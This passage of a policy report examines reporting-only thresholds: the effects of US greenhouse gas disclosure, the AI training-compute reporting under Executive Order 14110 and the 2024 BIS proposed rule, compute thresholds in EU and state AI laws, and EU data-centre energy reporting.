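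The 7% figure is less secure than Tomar's estimate for factories. Reporting plants were mostly large and non-reporting plants small, and during these years gas became cheap relative to coal. Reporting plants that burned coal or oil were much more likely to change fuel. Yang and colleagues argue that, without reporting, a coal plant just above the threshold would be no more likely to switch than a similar one just below it. Their argument is weakened because they compared all the plants on either side, not just those close to the threshold. New federal rules on mercury and other pollutants were also pushing old coal plants to close. Tomar (2022), an earlier version of the factory study, gives this as one reason for leaving power plants out.

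### Whether the emissions moved

Yang and colleagues think that companies shifted emissions from plants that had to report to plants that did not. In the abstract of the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance* version, they write that companies "strategically reallocate emissions between plants". If so, the threshold weakened the effect of disclosure by letting companies move emissions to plants that did not have to report them.

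The evidence for this is thin. The comparison group, companies with no reporting plants, supplies only about 50 of the 744 annual observations. The lower estimate of the rise at non-reporting plants, 25%, is significant only at the 10% level. The estimates are also approximate, because they are logarithmic changes stated as percentages. Converted exactly, they are rises of 28% and 74%.

A higher emission rate does not show that a plant took over work from another. A small plant that runs only during peak demand burns fuel each time it starts up, so its rate can rise when it runs less.

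The threshold also limits how much CO2 a company could hide in this way. Emissions at a reporting plant fell by an estimated 130 pounds or so per megawatt-hour, which is roughly 78,000 tonnes a year at a plant with the sample's average output. A non-reporting plant emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year in total, or it would have to report, and companies in the sample had on average fewer than two such plants. The small plants could have offset some of the reduction, but probably not most of it.

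The data may show no fall at company level partly because they are imprecise. When the test adjusts for lasting differences between companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a 7% fall to a 24% rise. This range barely includes an improvement as large as the one at the reporting plants, and it is also consistent with no improvement in emission rates.

Tomar also looked for a shift in production from American factories to foreign ones. He found that the cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily move production, such as cement and glass, so offshoring is unlikely to explain them. Factories that later left the GHGRP had reduced their emissions by about 33%. This suggests that many left because they really were emitting less, though it doesn't show whether some of their production had moved to smaller plants nearby.

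Companies can also remove emissions from their own accounts by selling a plant. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) used TRI data to show that companies under environmental pressure tended to sell polluting plants to buyers under less pressure, and that pollution did not decline afterwards. The researchers could see this because the plants kept reporting under their new owners. A register that collected only company totals would have shown a drop in the seller's emissions.

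### Other disclosure rules

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues also studied the GHGRP, but compared companies instead of plants. Companies that had to report lowered their carbon intensity more than others did, but their total emissions did not fall significantly more. Both results can be true, since a company that cuts its emissions per unit by 7% but produces 10% more emits about 2% more in total.

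Listed companies in Britain have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. Estimates of the resulting fall in emissions range from about 8% to 14%. Many of the plants in these studies already belonged to the EU carbon market, which priced and published their emissions, so here too the new rule mainly made existing figures more visible. Part of the fall may depend on the carbon price, since a company that pays for each tonne has another reason to act on its emissions figures.

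The European registers are harder to study in this way. EPER began in all participating countries at once, and most plants also had to comply with changing permit rules. Pulles and colleagues compared emissions from plants that reported the same pollutant in both 2001 and 2004, but they had no similar group of plants outside the register. A fall in methane or ammonia could therefore have come from the permit rules rather than from reporting.

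None of these studies shows what would happen if the GHGRP ended. A factory that bought a more efficient boiler in 2012 would probably keep it, so ending publication would not necessarily reverse the 7.9% reduction in emissions it may have caused. But managers would lose the comparison that might have prompted the next improvement. The research gives little support to EPA's assumption that emissions would not change at all, though that assumption is convenient for the agency's cost estimate.

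### Reports that only a regulator sees

Almost all of this evidence concerns published figures. Confidential reporting to a regulator could also reduce emissions, because managers may not know how much their plants emit until they have to measure it. Tomar notes in the 2022 version that some companies reportedly didn't know the volume of their toxic releases before the TRI. A company might also expect the regulator to question a high figure.

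Tomar tested whether US factories cut emissions in 2010 and 2011, when they had to measure them but EPA had not yet published the results. The GHGRP did not exist in 2008 and 2009, so he estimated each factory's CO2 for those years from its reported carbon monoxide, which comes from the same fuel. These estimates were rough, explaining only 42% of the variation when he checked them against actual figures.

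Tomar found that emissions fell by about 11% after publication but did not change significantly in the two years before it. The 95% confidence interval for those two years ran from a 3% fall to an 11% rise. If the estimates are sound, a large reduction before publication is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Tomar treats the effect of measurement alone as uncertain.

Those two years were also a poor test of confidential reporting. EPA received the first reports by the end of September 2011 and published them less than four months later. Companies had known since 2009 that their reports would be published, so some could have started cutting emissions early to avoid embarrassment. Others may have waited to see how they compared with other companies before cutting. Companies would have had neither reason under a permanently confidential rule.

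American drinking water suppliers already sent test results to state regulators when a 1996 law required them to send customers an annual report as well. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Reporting to customers thus appears to have achieved a good deal that reporting to regulators alone had not. Those suppliers were also subject to legal limits on contaminants, so the study shows that disclosure helped enforce existing limits, but not what a confidential report would do where there is no limit to enforce.

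A government that keeps reports confidential therefore has little basis for expecting the 7% or 8% reductions that researchers have linked to publishing greenhouse gas data. Competitors can't compare themselves with figures they never see, and investors and newspapers can't react to them. Confidential reports may still be worth collecting, but the case for them depends mainly on what the regulator will do with the information.

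## Reporting thresholds for AI training runs

The US government's main attempt to collect information on AI training used confidential reports. It began on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and ended in January 2025, before companies had to report regularly.

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The requirement also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a set of connected machines that can train a model together.

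A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. The order counted a model as dual-use if it was good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or if someone could easily modify it to become so. A developer can't be sure of that before training the model. The order therefore set size thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own:

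| What | Threshold in the 2023 order |
| --- | --- |
| Any model | Training compute above 10^26 operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Training compute above 10^23 operations |
| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences can be useful to a specialist at a much smaller size than a chatbot.

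The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40%, the run would take 29 days:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds

Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were among the fastest on sale in 2023. The government would thus learn from cluster reports who could train a very large model within about a month, and from model reports who planned to train one.

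Developers can estimate training compute in advance. A common approximation for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations to train, just under the threshold. With 35 trillion tokens, it takes 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

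The order set no limit on how large a model could be or what a company could do with it. On testing, section 4.2 required companies only to report the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, although the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes the section as imposing both testing and reporting requirements. Until official guidance on such tests existed, companies had to describe "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", and a company that had done none could say so. The order therefore contains the clearest example of a reporting-only threshold among AI rules.

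Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Refineries similarly report to the GHGRP on fuel that other people burn.

### The quarterly reports proposed in 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys defence industries, proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered US companies and their foreign branches, US citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States.

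Suppose that in April a company plans to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September. It would have to email BIS by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covers plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to reply to any request for clarification. It would have to notify BIS again in July. Once it had no more large runs or clusters to report, it would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop notifying BIS.

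BIS's questions had to cover the company's training plans, its defences against theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy), and the results of red-team tests. BIS could also ask about other safety or national security matters. Bullock (2024) noted in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. BIS could therefore have changed its questions as models changed, without writing a new rule. Companies couldn't tell from the rule how much they would eventually have to disclose.

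BIS kept the 10^26 threshold but moved the biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the connection-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. A company could no longer avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings, unless the link between them was slower than that.

The rule also specified how to count operations. A basic step in training multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and BIS counted this as two operations. A developer who counted it as one would record a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 0.75 × 10^26 and might conclude that the run did not need to be reported.

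The unit to which the threshold applied was less clear. The 2023 order referred to the compute used to train a model, and the proposed rule to a single training run. A developer might use 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model on text and another 0.4 × 10^26 to improve its reasoning. The total is above the threshold, but if these are separate runs, neither is. BIS defined training broadly enough to include the second stage but did not say whether to add the stages together. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities that did not count.

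BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It said all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That threshold was aimed mainly at future models, so the low number of companies reporting was not a sign that it had failed.

### What companies reported before the order ended

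Without waiting for the rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, connects this survey with a White House statement that month that the Commerce Department was already requiring reports. In October 2024 the White House said that companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters.

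The survey answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how complete or useful they were. SIIA, a software industry association, suggested changes to the survey in its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024), and its comments indicate some of the questions. The survey apparently covered scores on standard tests of ability, the role of outside evaluators, and when a company would pause development or deployment. SIIA thought the question about pausing was too simple, because companies would more often check whether they had the right safeguards.

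Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, and the quarterly reports never began.

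Under the 2023 order, BIS showed that it could survey a small group of large companies and get answers. It never ran the quarterly reporting system, and cloud companies never began reporting on their foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on technical ways to enforce compute rules, therefore overstates what the order achieved when it argues that the order showed compute reporting is administratively feasible.

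The reporting threshold was soon used for export control too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which required companies to get a licence to export the weights of certain unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and restricted who abroad could receive them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. Companies had feared that EPA's 25,000-tonne reporting threshold would also be used to impose restrictions.

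### What the reports were for

Because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, it had to explain the reports in terms of national defence. It said the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models to the defence industry, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and how well companies protected them from attack. It also wanted early notice of capabilities that an adversary could use. BIS presented subsidies or other support for the industry as possible responses, so the reports could have led to help for developers as well as restrictions.

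Researchers usually give the broader reason that developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that sharing safety information with government, other companies and civil society would make new risks easier to see. Bullock adds that officials need practice. An agency that has read several years of reports should be better at deciding what to ask and at recognising an unusual answer.

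These arguments support reporting in general. The case for using compute to decide who reports is that it is easy to measure and developers can't easily do without it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which a few companies make and which are difficult to hide in large numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a threshold based on training compute should be used as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

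BIS did not say what decisions it would base on companies' answers. The proposed rule would not have given BIS the power to delay a model's release, even if the company reported that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Officials could still have warned other agencies, pressed the company to add safeguards or asked Congress for new powers.

### Objections to the authority, the risk of leaks and the burden

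Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President demand information from companies. Before proposing the reporting rule, BIS had mostly used this power for one-off studies of an industry. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called the proposal an abuse of emergency powers and objected that the duty to report would be "ongoing and indefinite".

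Bullock replies that nothing in section 705 limits it to one-off studies. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. He thought a lawsuit unlikely, because the plaintiff would probably have to be a company required to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both commented on the proposal, and neither opposed mandatory reporting in principle.

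Bullock's reading of the statute is persuasive, but the programme had another legal weakness. Congress had not asked for these reports, so a new president could stop them by signing an order. EPA, by contrast, has spent more than a year trying to repeal a finished regulation that Congress had funded.

Companies were more worried about leaks. A report could reveal when a company planned to train its next model and how it protected the weights, which would interest rivals and foreign spies. Section 705 forbids the government from publishing the answers unless the President decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. SIIA and CCIA still wanted BIS to state that the answers were exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). That law already exempts material that another statute protects, so the statement would mostly have served to reassure companies.

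A ban on publication doesn't protect the reports from theft. BIS proposed to receive the notices by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email gives little protection if an intruder can read the inbox. It asked for an isolated system with tight access controls. The objection was sound, but the remedy was inexpensive, so BIS had no reason to abandon the reports.

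BIS estimated that reporting would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, which is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter. CCIA said that this "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA agreed that it was too low, but neither offered another figure. At an assumed $150 an hour, 333 hours cost $50,000. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40% of full speed, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Even if the true burden were ten times BIS's estimate, a company's annual reporting would cost less than half a percent as much as one such run.

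The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and Anthropic both asked for less frequent reports, the Chamber annually and Anthropic twice a year. Each report would have covered the next six months, so Anthropic's schedule would still have given the government notice of every run that companies had planned by the reporting date, with little loss of advance notice. Annual reports would have removed much of that notice because they would have left half of each year uncovered, and a company could have planned, trained and released a model before its next report was due. To avoid this gap, an annual report would have had to cover a full year, and plans that far ahead are less reliable.

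SIIA also warned that BIS might collect more information than it could read. BIS was probably at greater risk of being overwhelmed than the companies were, because every reporting company would send it answers on unfamiliar technical subjects each quarter.

Some supporters asked BIS to collect more information. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed that companies disclose unexpected model behaviour within a week of discovering it. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, asked for a voluntary channel for employees and outsiders to report through. Such a channel could also have helped BIS find false or incomplete answers, which it would otherwise have had few ways to detect.

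### Compute as a measure of risk

Omaar (2024) argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that a compute threshold may miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Her think tank, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), said in a longer submission that central reporting could discourage people from contributing to such projects. This seems unlikely for most contributors, because fixing code or adapting a small model takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. The organisation that paid for the large run would file the report. If many volunteers pooled their machines for one run, it would be less clear who had to file.

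The point about missed models is stronger, and supporters of compute thresholds largely accept it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, which is itself an imperfect guide to the harm it will cause. The paper still favours using compute to select models for scrutiny, because it is relatively easy to measure, but advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

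That distinction favours reporting-only thresholds. When a harmless model crosses one, the developer loses some staff time, whereas requiring permission to train at the same threshold could delay a useful product by months. Both rules miss dangerous models below the threshold.

Such models are likely to become more common as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train by using 1.25 × 10^25. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation, to get much of the larger model's ability with far less compute.

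The largest training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations and 81 with more than 10^26, with the number rising faster each year. These are median projections from past trends, so the exact figures matter less than the direction. A fixed threshold will cover more and more models, including many no longer near the frontier.

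Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models but miss more of the efficiently trained ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. Regular updates keep the number of reports manageable but can't correct for how efficiently each developer trains. A regulator could add a second test based on measured capabilities, but it would lose some of the advance notice because developers can only measure a model's capabilities after at least partly training it.

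*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". They are less simple if companies count compute differently. SIIA and CCIA both recommended that BIS use a calculation method drawn up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. BIS had good reason to want a common method, as EPA did when it required all facilities to use the same equations, but it would need to check that the Forum's method didn't leave out stages of training.

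### Checking the figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or discover an unreported run, so regulators depend on what companies tell them.

Cluster reports would have allowed a rough check on claims about training runs. A cluster at the 10^20 threshold that ran all year at 40% of full speed would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If its owner claimed to have trained a model with 10^28 operations in that year, it must have used other clusters too. The cluster's capacity alone wouldn't show how many training runs the owner had completed, because it could handle 12 runs of 10^26 operations in a year, or none if the company used it to serve customers.

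### Thresholds in current laws

Europe and some American states now use training compute to decide which developers have duties. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells developers to estimate compute before the main training run, so the notice can arrive before the model exists.

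A company that gives notice must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. The compute figure therefore creates only a presumption of systemic risk, but the notification is still part of a control requirement. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk but keeps companies' confidential information private.

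California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold and adds a second one based on revenue. The law counts later fine-tuning and other substantial changes towards a model's total compute, which avoids the ambiguity in BIS's proposal. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is largely similar but also requires large developers to register with the state.

| Law and developers covered | Reporting duties | Other duties |
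| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission; report serious incidents | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and secure the model |
| SB 53, above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state | Do not retaliate against whistleblowers |
| SB 53, above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Also send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Also publish and follow a safety framework |
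| RAISE Act, above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Register with the state; report safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework |

SB 53 comes closest to a reporting-only threshold for developers with revenue of $500 million or less. They must disclose information about their models and incidents, but the law doesn't regulate how they build or test their models. This group is small because few companies with revenue that low can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. Those that can include well-funded start-ups.

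Larger developers in California have to follow the safety framework they publish. They choose much of its content, so the requirement is lighter than a standard set by a regulator, but violating the framework is still illegal. New York's registration requirement would be reporting-only on its own, but the companies that have to register also have to follow a framework.

California's SB 53 uses training compute to decide which companies it covers, but it does not require them to announce planned runs or state how much compute they used. Its transparency and incident reports therefore would not give officials the information BIS wanted in 2024. The law is better suited to informing the public about released models, although California exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from disclosure under its public records law.

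### Voluntary access and wider proposals

The Trump administration addressed frontier models again in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Under the order, developers can voluntarily let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The White House withdrew that draft in May after the President reportedly raised concerns that it would hold American companies back in competition with China.

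The order expressly rules out licensing and preclearance. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets it as an attempt to gain visibility into advanced models without a formal approval process. Biden's order had much the same aim but a different method. Under Trump's order, officials can test a model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of its own tests, but only if the company agrees, and only shortly before release. The quarterly notices under Biden's order would have been compulsory, would often have come before training began, and would have included models that a company meant to keep for its own use.

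Some researchers would combine advance notice with much stronger powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify their government before each frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. It argues that the burden would be low because only a few companies can carry out such runs, each only once or twice a year.

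The topics closely resemble BIS's questions, but under this plan only developers who accepted oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky frontier models, and access to the latest chips could depend on taking part. Notifying would then be part of applying for permission. Opponents of the 2024 rule who feared that reporting would lead to control could cite this proposal. The proposal's supporters would reply that it states the controls openly and that legislators would have to approve them separately.

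## Energy reporting by data centres

Computing uses electricity, so a government can learn something about computing capacity from energy reports, even if it collects them for another purpose. The EU has collected such reports from data centres since 2024. Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), a law on energy efficiency, establishes the duty to report, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details.

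A data centre must report if it has at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed IT power, meaning the combined nominal demand of its servers, storage and network equipment. Cooling doesn't count, so a centre with 450 kW of servers and 200 kW of cooling is below the threshold. Reaching 500 kW triggers no limit on energy or water, which makes this a reporting-only threshold. The same directive adds a control requirement at a higher level, where centres with a total energy input above 1 megawatt (MW) must use their waste heat unless they can show that this isn't feasible.

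### What operators report and what the public sees

Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, though the first deadline was 15 September 2024. An operator files separately for each location, and if several operators share a campus, each files for its own centre. Centres that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt. Member states can go further than the EU rule, and Germany requires reports from centres of 300 kW or more.

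National authorities can see the entries for their own territory, and the Commission can see them all. The public database contains much less:

| Information | Authorities | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, owner, operator and municipality | Each centre | Nothing |
| Installed IT power | Each centre | National and EU totals |
| Energy and water use | Each centre | National and EU totals |
| Efficiency ratios | Each centre | Averages by country, type and size |
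| Server capacity, storage and data traffic | Each centre | Nothing |

The database gives averages for a type or size of centre only if the group includes at least three centres. The directive calls for operators to publish their own figures, apart from trade secrets, but the 2024 regulation classes every individual entry in the database as commercially confidential. An operator therefore can't look up a competitor in the database, whereas American factory managers could look up theirs after EPA published its greenhouse gas data.

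### The first reporting round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, analyses the reports received by 20 June 2025, nine months after the first deadline. It counts 770 centres, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. The share varied widely between countries:

| Country | Estimated centres | Centres that reported | Share |
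| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |

Estonia did send figures for three centres, but as ranges, which the researchers couldn't use.

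The 35% figure is not a true response rate, because nobody knows how many of the estimated 2,199 centres exceed the 500 kW reporting threshold. The estimate itself comes largely from an online directory that operators join voluntarily. The study counts only 608 reporting centres above the threshold, so the response rate was about 28% if all 2,199 had to report, or about 37% if a quarter of them were too small.

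The number of reporting centres is also a poor measure of how much of the industry's capacity the reports cover. Irish data centres used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2023, so the missing Irish reports matter more than most. The reporting centres used an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, or about 15 terawatt-hours (TWh) in total across about 750 usable entries. According to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news article, the Commission puts EU data centres' consumption at 68 TWh in 2024, using figures from the International Energy Agency. By this rough comparison, the first round covered a little over a fifth of the electricity. The two figures are for different years, and the larger one presumably includes centres too small to report.

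The same calculation fails for installed power. The reported average is 17 MW, but the median is 1.3 MW. Multiplying the average by the number of usable entries gives about 12 gigawatts (GW), which is InfoCom's figure for the capacity of the entire EU in 2025. Yet the reporting centres' electricity use corresponds to a steady draw of only 1.7 GW. Some operators probably entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts, and a few such errors would make the average unreliable. There is no sound estimate of the share of capacity that the reports cover.

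The researchers looked for errors of this kind by dividing each centre's annual energy use by its installed power, which gives the hours it would have to run at full load. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result is impossible. About 31% of centres failed this test, mostly with results above 8,760 or below 50. The researchers rated 76.8% of centres as reliable overall, but this figure is hard to accept as it stands, because they listed only 151 centres as unreliable while 183 failed the full-load test.

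Simpler checks caught much less. For example, 99% of the entries passed a test of whether a centre's total energy use was at least as high as its IT equipment's. An operator who got both figures wrong by the same factor would still pass.

### Why reports were missing

Some gaps came from governments. According to the European Commission study, Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Operators also had trouble with the new software, especially when uploading many reports at once.

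Colocation is a more lasting problem. The 54% of reporting centres that offer it rent space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. The operator is responsible for the report but may not know what equipment its customers run, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it does know. The regulation lets these operators collect figures from customers through an anonymous internal system, and for the first two rounds it let them report server and storage capacity for only part of their floor space.

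Late uploads should become rarer as operators get used to the system. Colocation will keep causing gaps unless customers have to give operators the information. The US greenhouse gas programme would have similar gaps if a factory's tenants could withhold their fuel bills.

### From reports to labels and minimum standards

The Commission planned from the start to do more than collect data. In a March 2026 draft, the European Commission (2026) calls the 2024 reporting rule "a first step" towards rating data centres. On 21 September it published the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), and Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), published on 9 November, still describes the scheme as a proposal, with the first labels expected in August 2027.

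The database will generate each label from the operator's own report. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the labels grade power usage effectiveness (PUE), among other things. This is the ratio of a centre's total energy use to the energy used by its IT equipment:

PUE = total energy ÷ IT energy

A data centre with a PUE of 1.15 or less gets an A, and one with a PUE above 1.9 gets a G. The labels will be public, but they won't show a centre's total electricity use, and the rest of its entry will stay confidential.

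This grading uses reported data more directly than most examples in the environmental record, because each operator's grade depends on the figure it reports. That also gives operators a reason to adjust the figure in their favour. Suppose a centre uses 12 GWh in total and 10 GWh for its IT equipment, a PUE of 1.2. If it counted 0.5 GWh of cooling as IT energy, its PUE would fall to 1.14 and it would get an A.

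Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objects that the draft label ignored the efficiency of the IT equipment. This is a serious omission because a centre can cut its electricity use and still get a worse PUE. A centre that used 10 GWh for servers and 3 GWh for everything else would have a PUE of 1.3. If better servers did the same work with 6 GWh, and the rest fell only to 2.4 GWh, the PUE would rise to 1.4 even though the centre used 35% less electricity.

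The next step would be a control requirement. The Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026 and plans to present a proposal in the second quarter of 2027. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) says the standards would apply to new or retrofitted centres and cover energy efficiency, water and waste heat. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a news item from an EU agency, says the supporting study runs for 24 months from early 2026, so the proposal is due well before the study ends.

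*Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, opposes minimum standards for now because there have been too few reporting rounds to provide a robust baseline. The first round supports this complaint, since it missed most centres and those that reported may well be the ones that measure their energy use most carefully. Their average efficiency could therefore be better than the industry's. In May 2026, a year after the second deadline, the European Commission still listed a detailed analysis of only the first round.

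The objection will be weaker by the time of the proposal, when operators should have completed three rounds of reporting. A standard also doesn't require perfect data, because engineers can work out what PUE a new building can achieve without knowing the figure for every old one. It is harder to determine what improving existing centres would cost. The annual reports don't include costs, so the Commission has to get them from the consultation and its study.

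So far, the reports have served mainly as background for the standards. *Assessment of the next steps to promote the energy performance*, by Beucker, Marx and colleagues, uses data from more than 700 facilities to explore both ratings and minimum standards. Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law already requires existing centres to reach an average PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030.

### An American survey that failed on procedure

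In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, can require energy suppliers and major energy users to provide data under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. Unlike the EU directive, this law sets no size threshold for data centres. The EIA decides whom to survey, but before collecting data it must get approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally involves two rounds of public comment.

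In January 2024 EIA got emergency approval to skip those rounds and survey cryptocurrency miners, whose data centres run specialised chips around the clock. An industry group and a mining company sued the next month, arguing that there was no emergency, and a federal court in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. In March EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to start again with ordinary public comment. The dispute was about the emergency approval, so it did not affect EIA's power to survey large electricity users.

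### What energy figures reveal about computing

The EU threshold of 500 kW is low enough to cover any site that matters for training large AI models. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10 kW, so 500 kW can power about 400 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips would take 20 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster at the threshold in the 2023 US order would have about 100,000 such chips and need 125 MW, which is 250 times the EU threshold.

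Energy use also puts a ceiling on how much computing a site did. At 1.25 kW per chip, including its share of the server, the 69 million chip-hours needed for a training run of 10^26 operations come to:

69 million hours × 1.25 kW ≈ 87 GWh

The median centre in the first EU round used 5.4 GWh a year for its IT equipment, so it would have needed 16 years to complete the run. A site that reported 500 GWh could have completed five such runs in a year. An authority could use energy reports to rule out most sites and draw up a short list of the rest, with their owners and locations.

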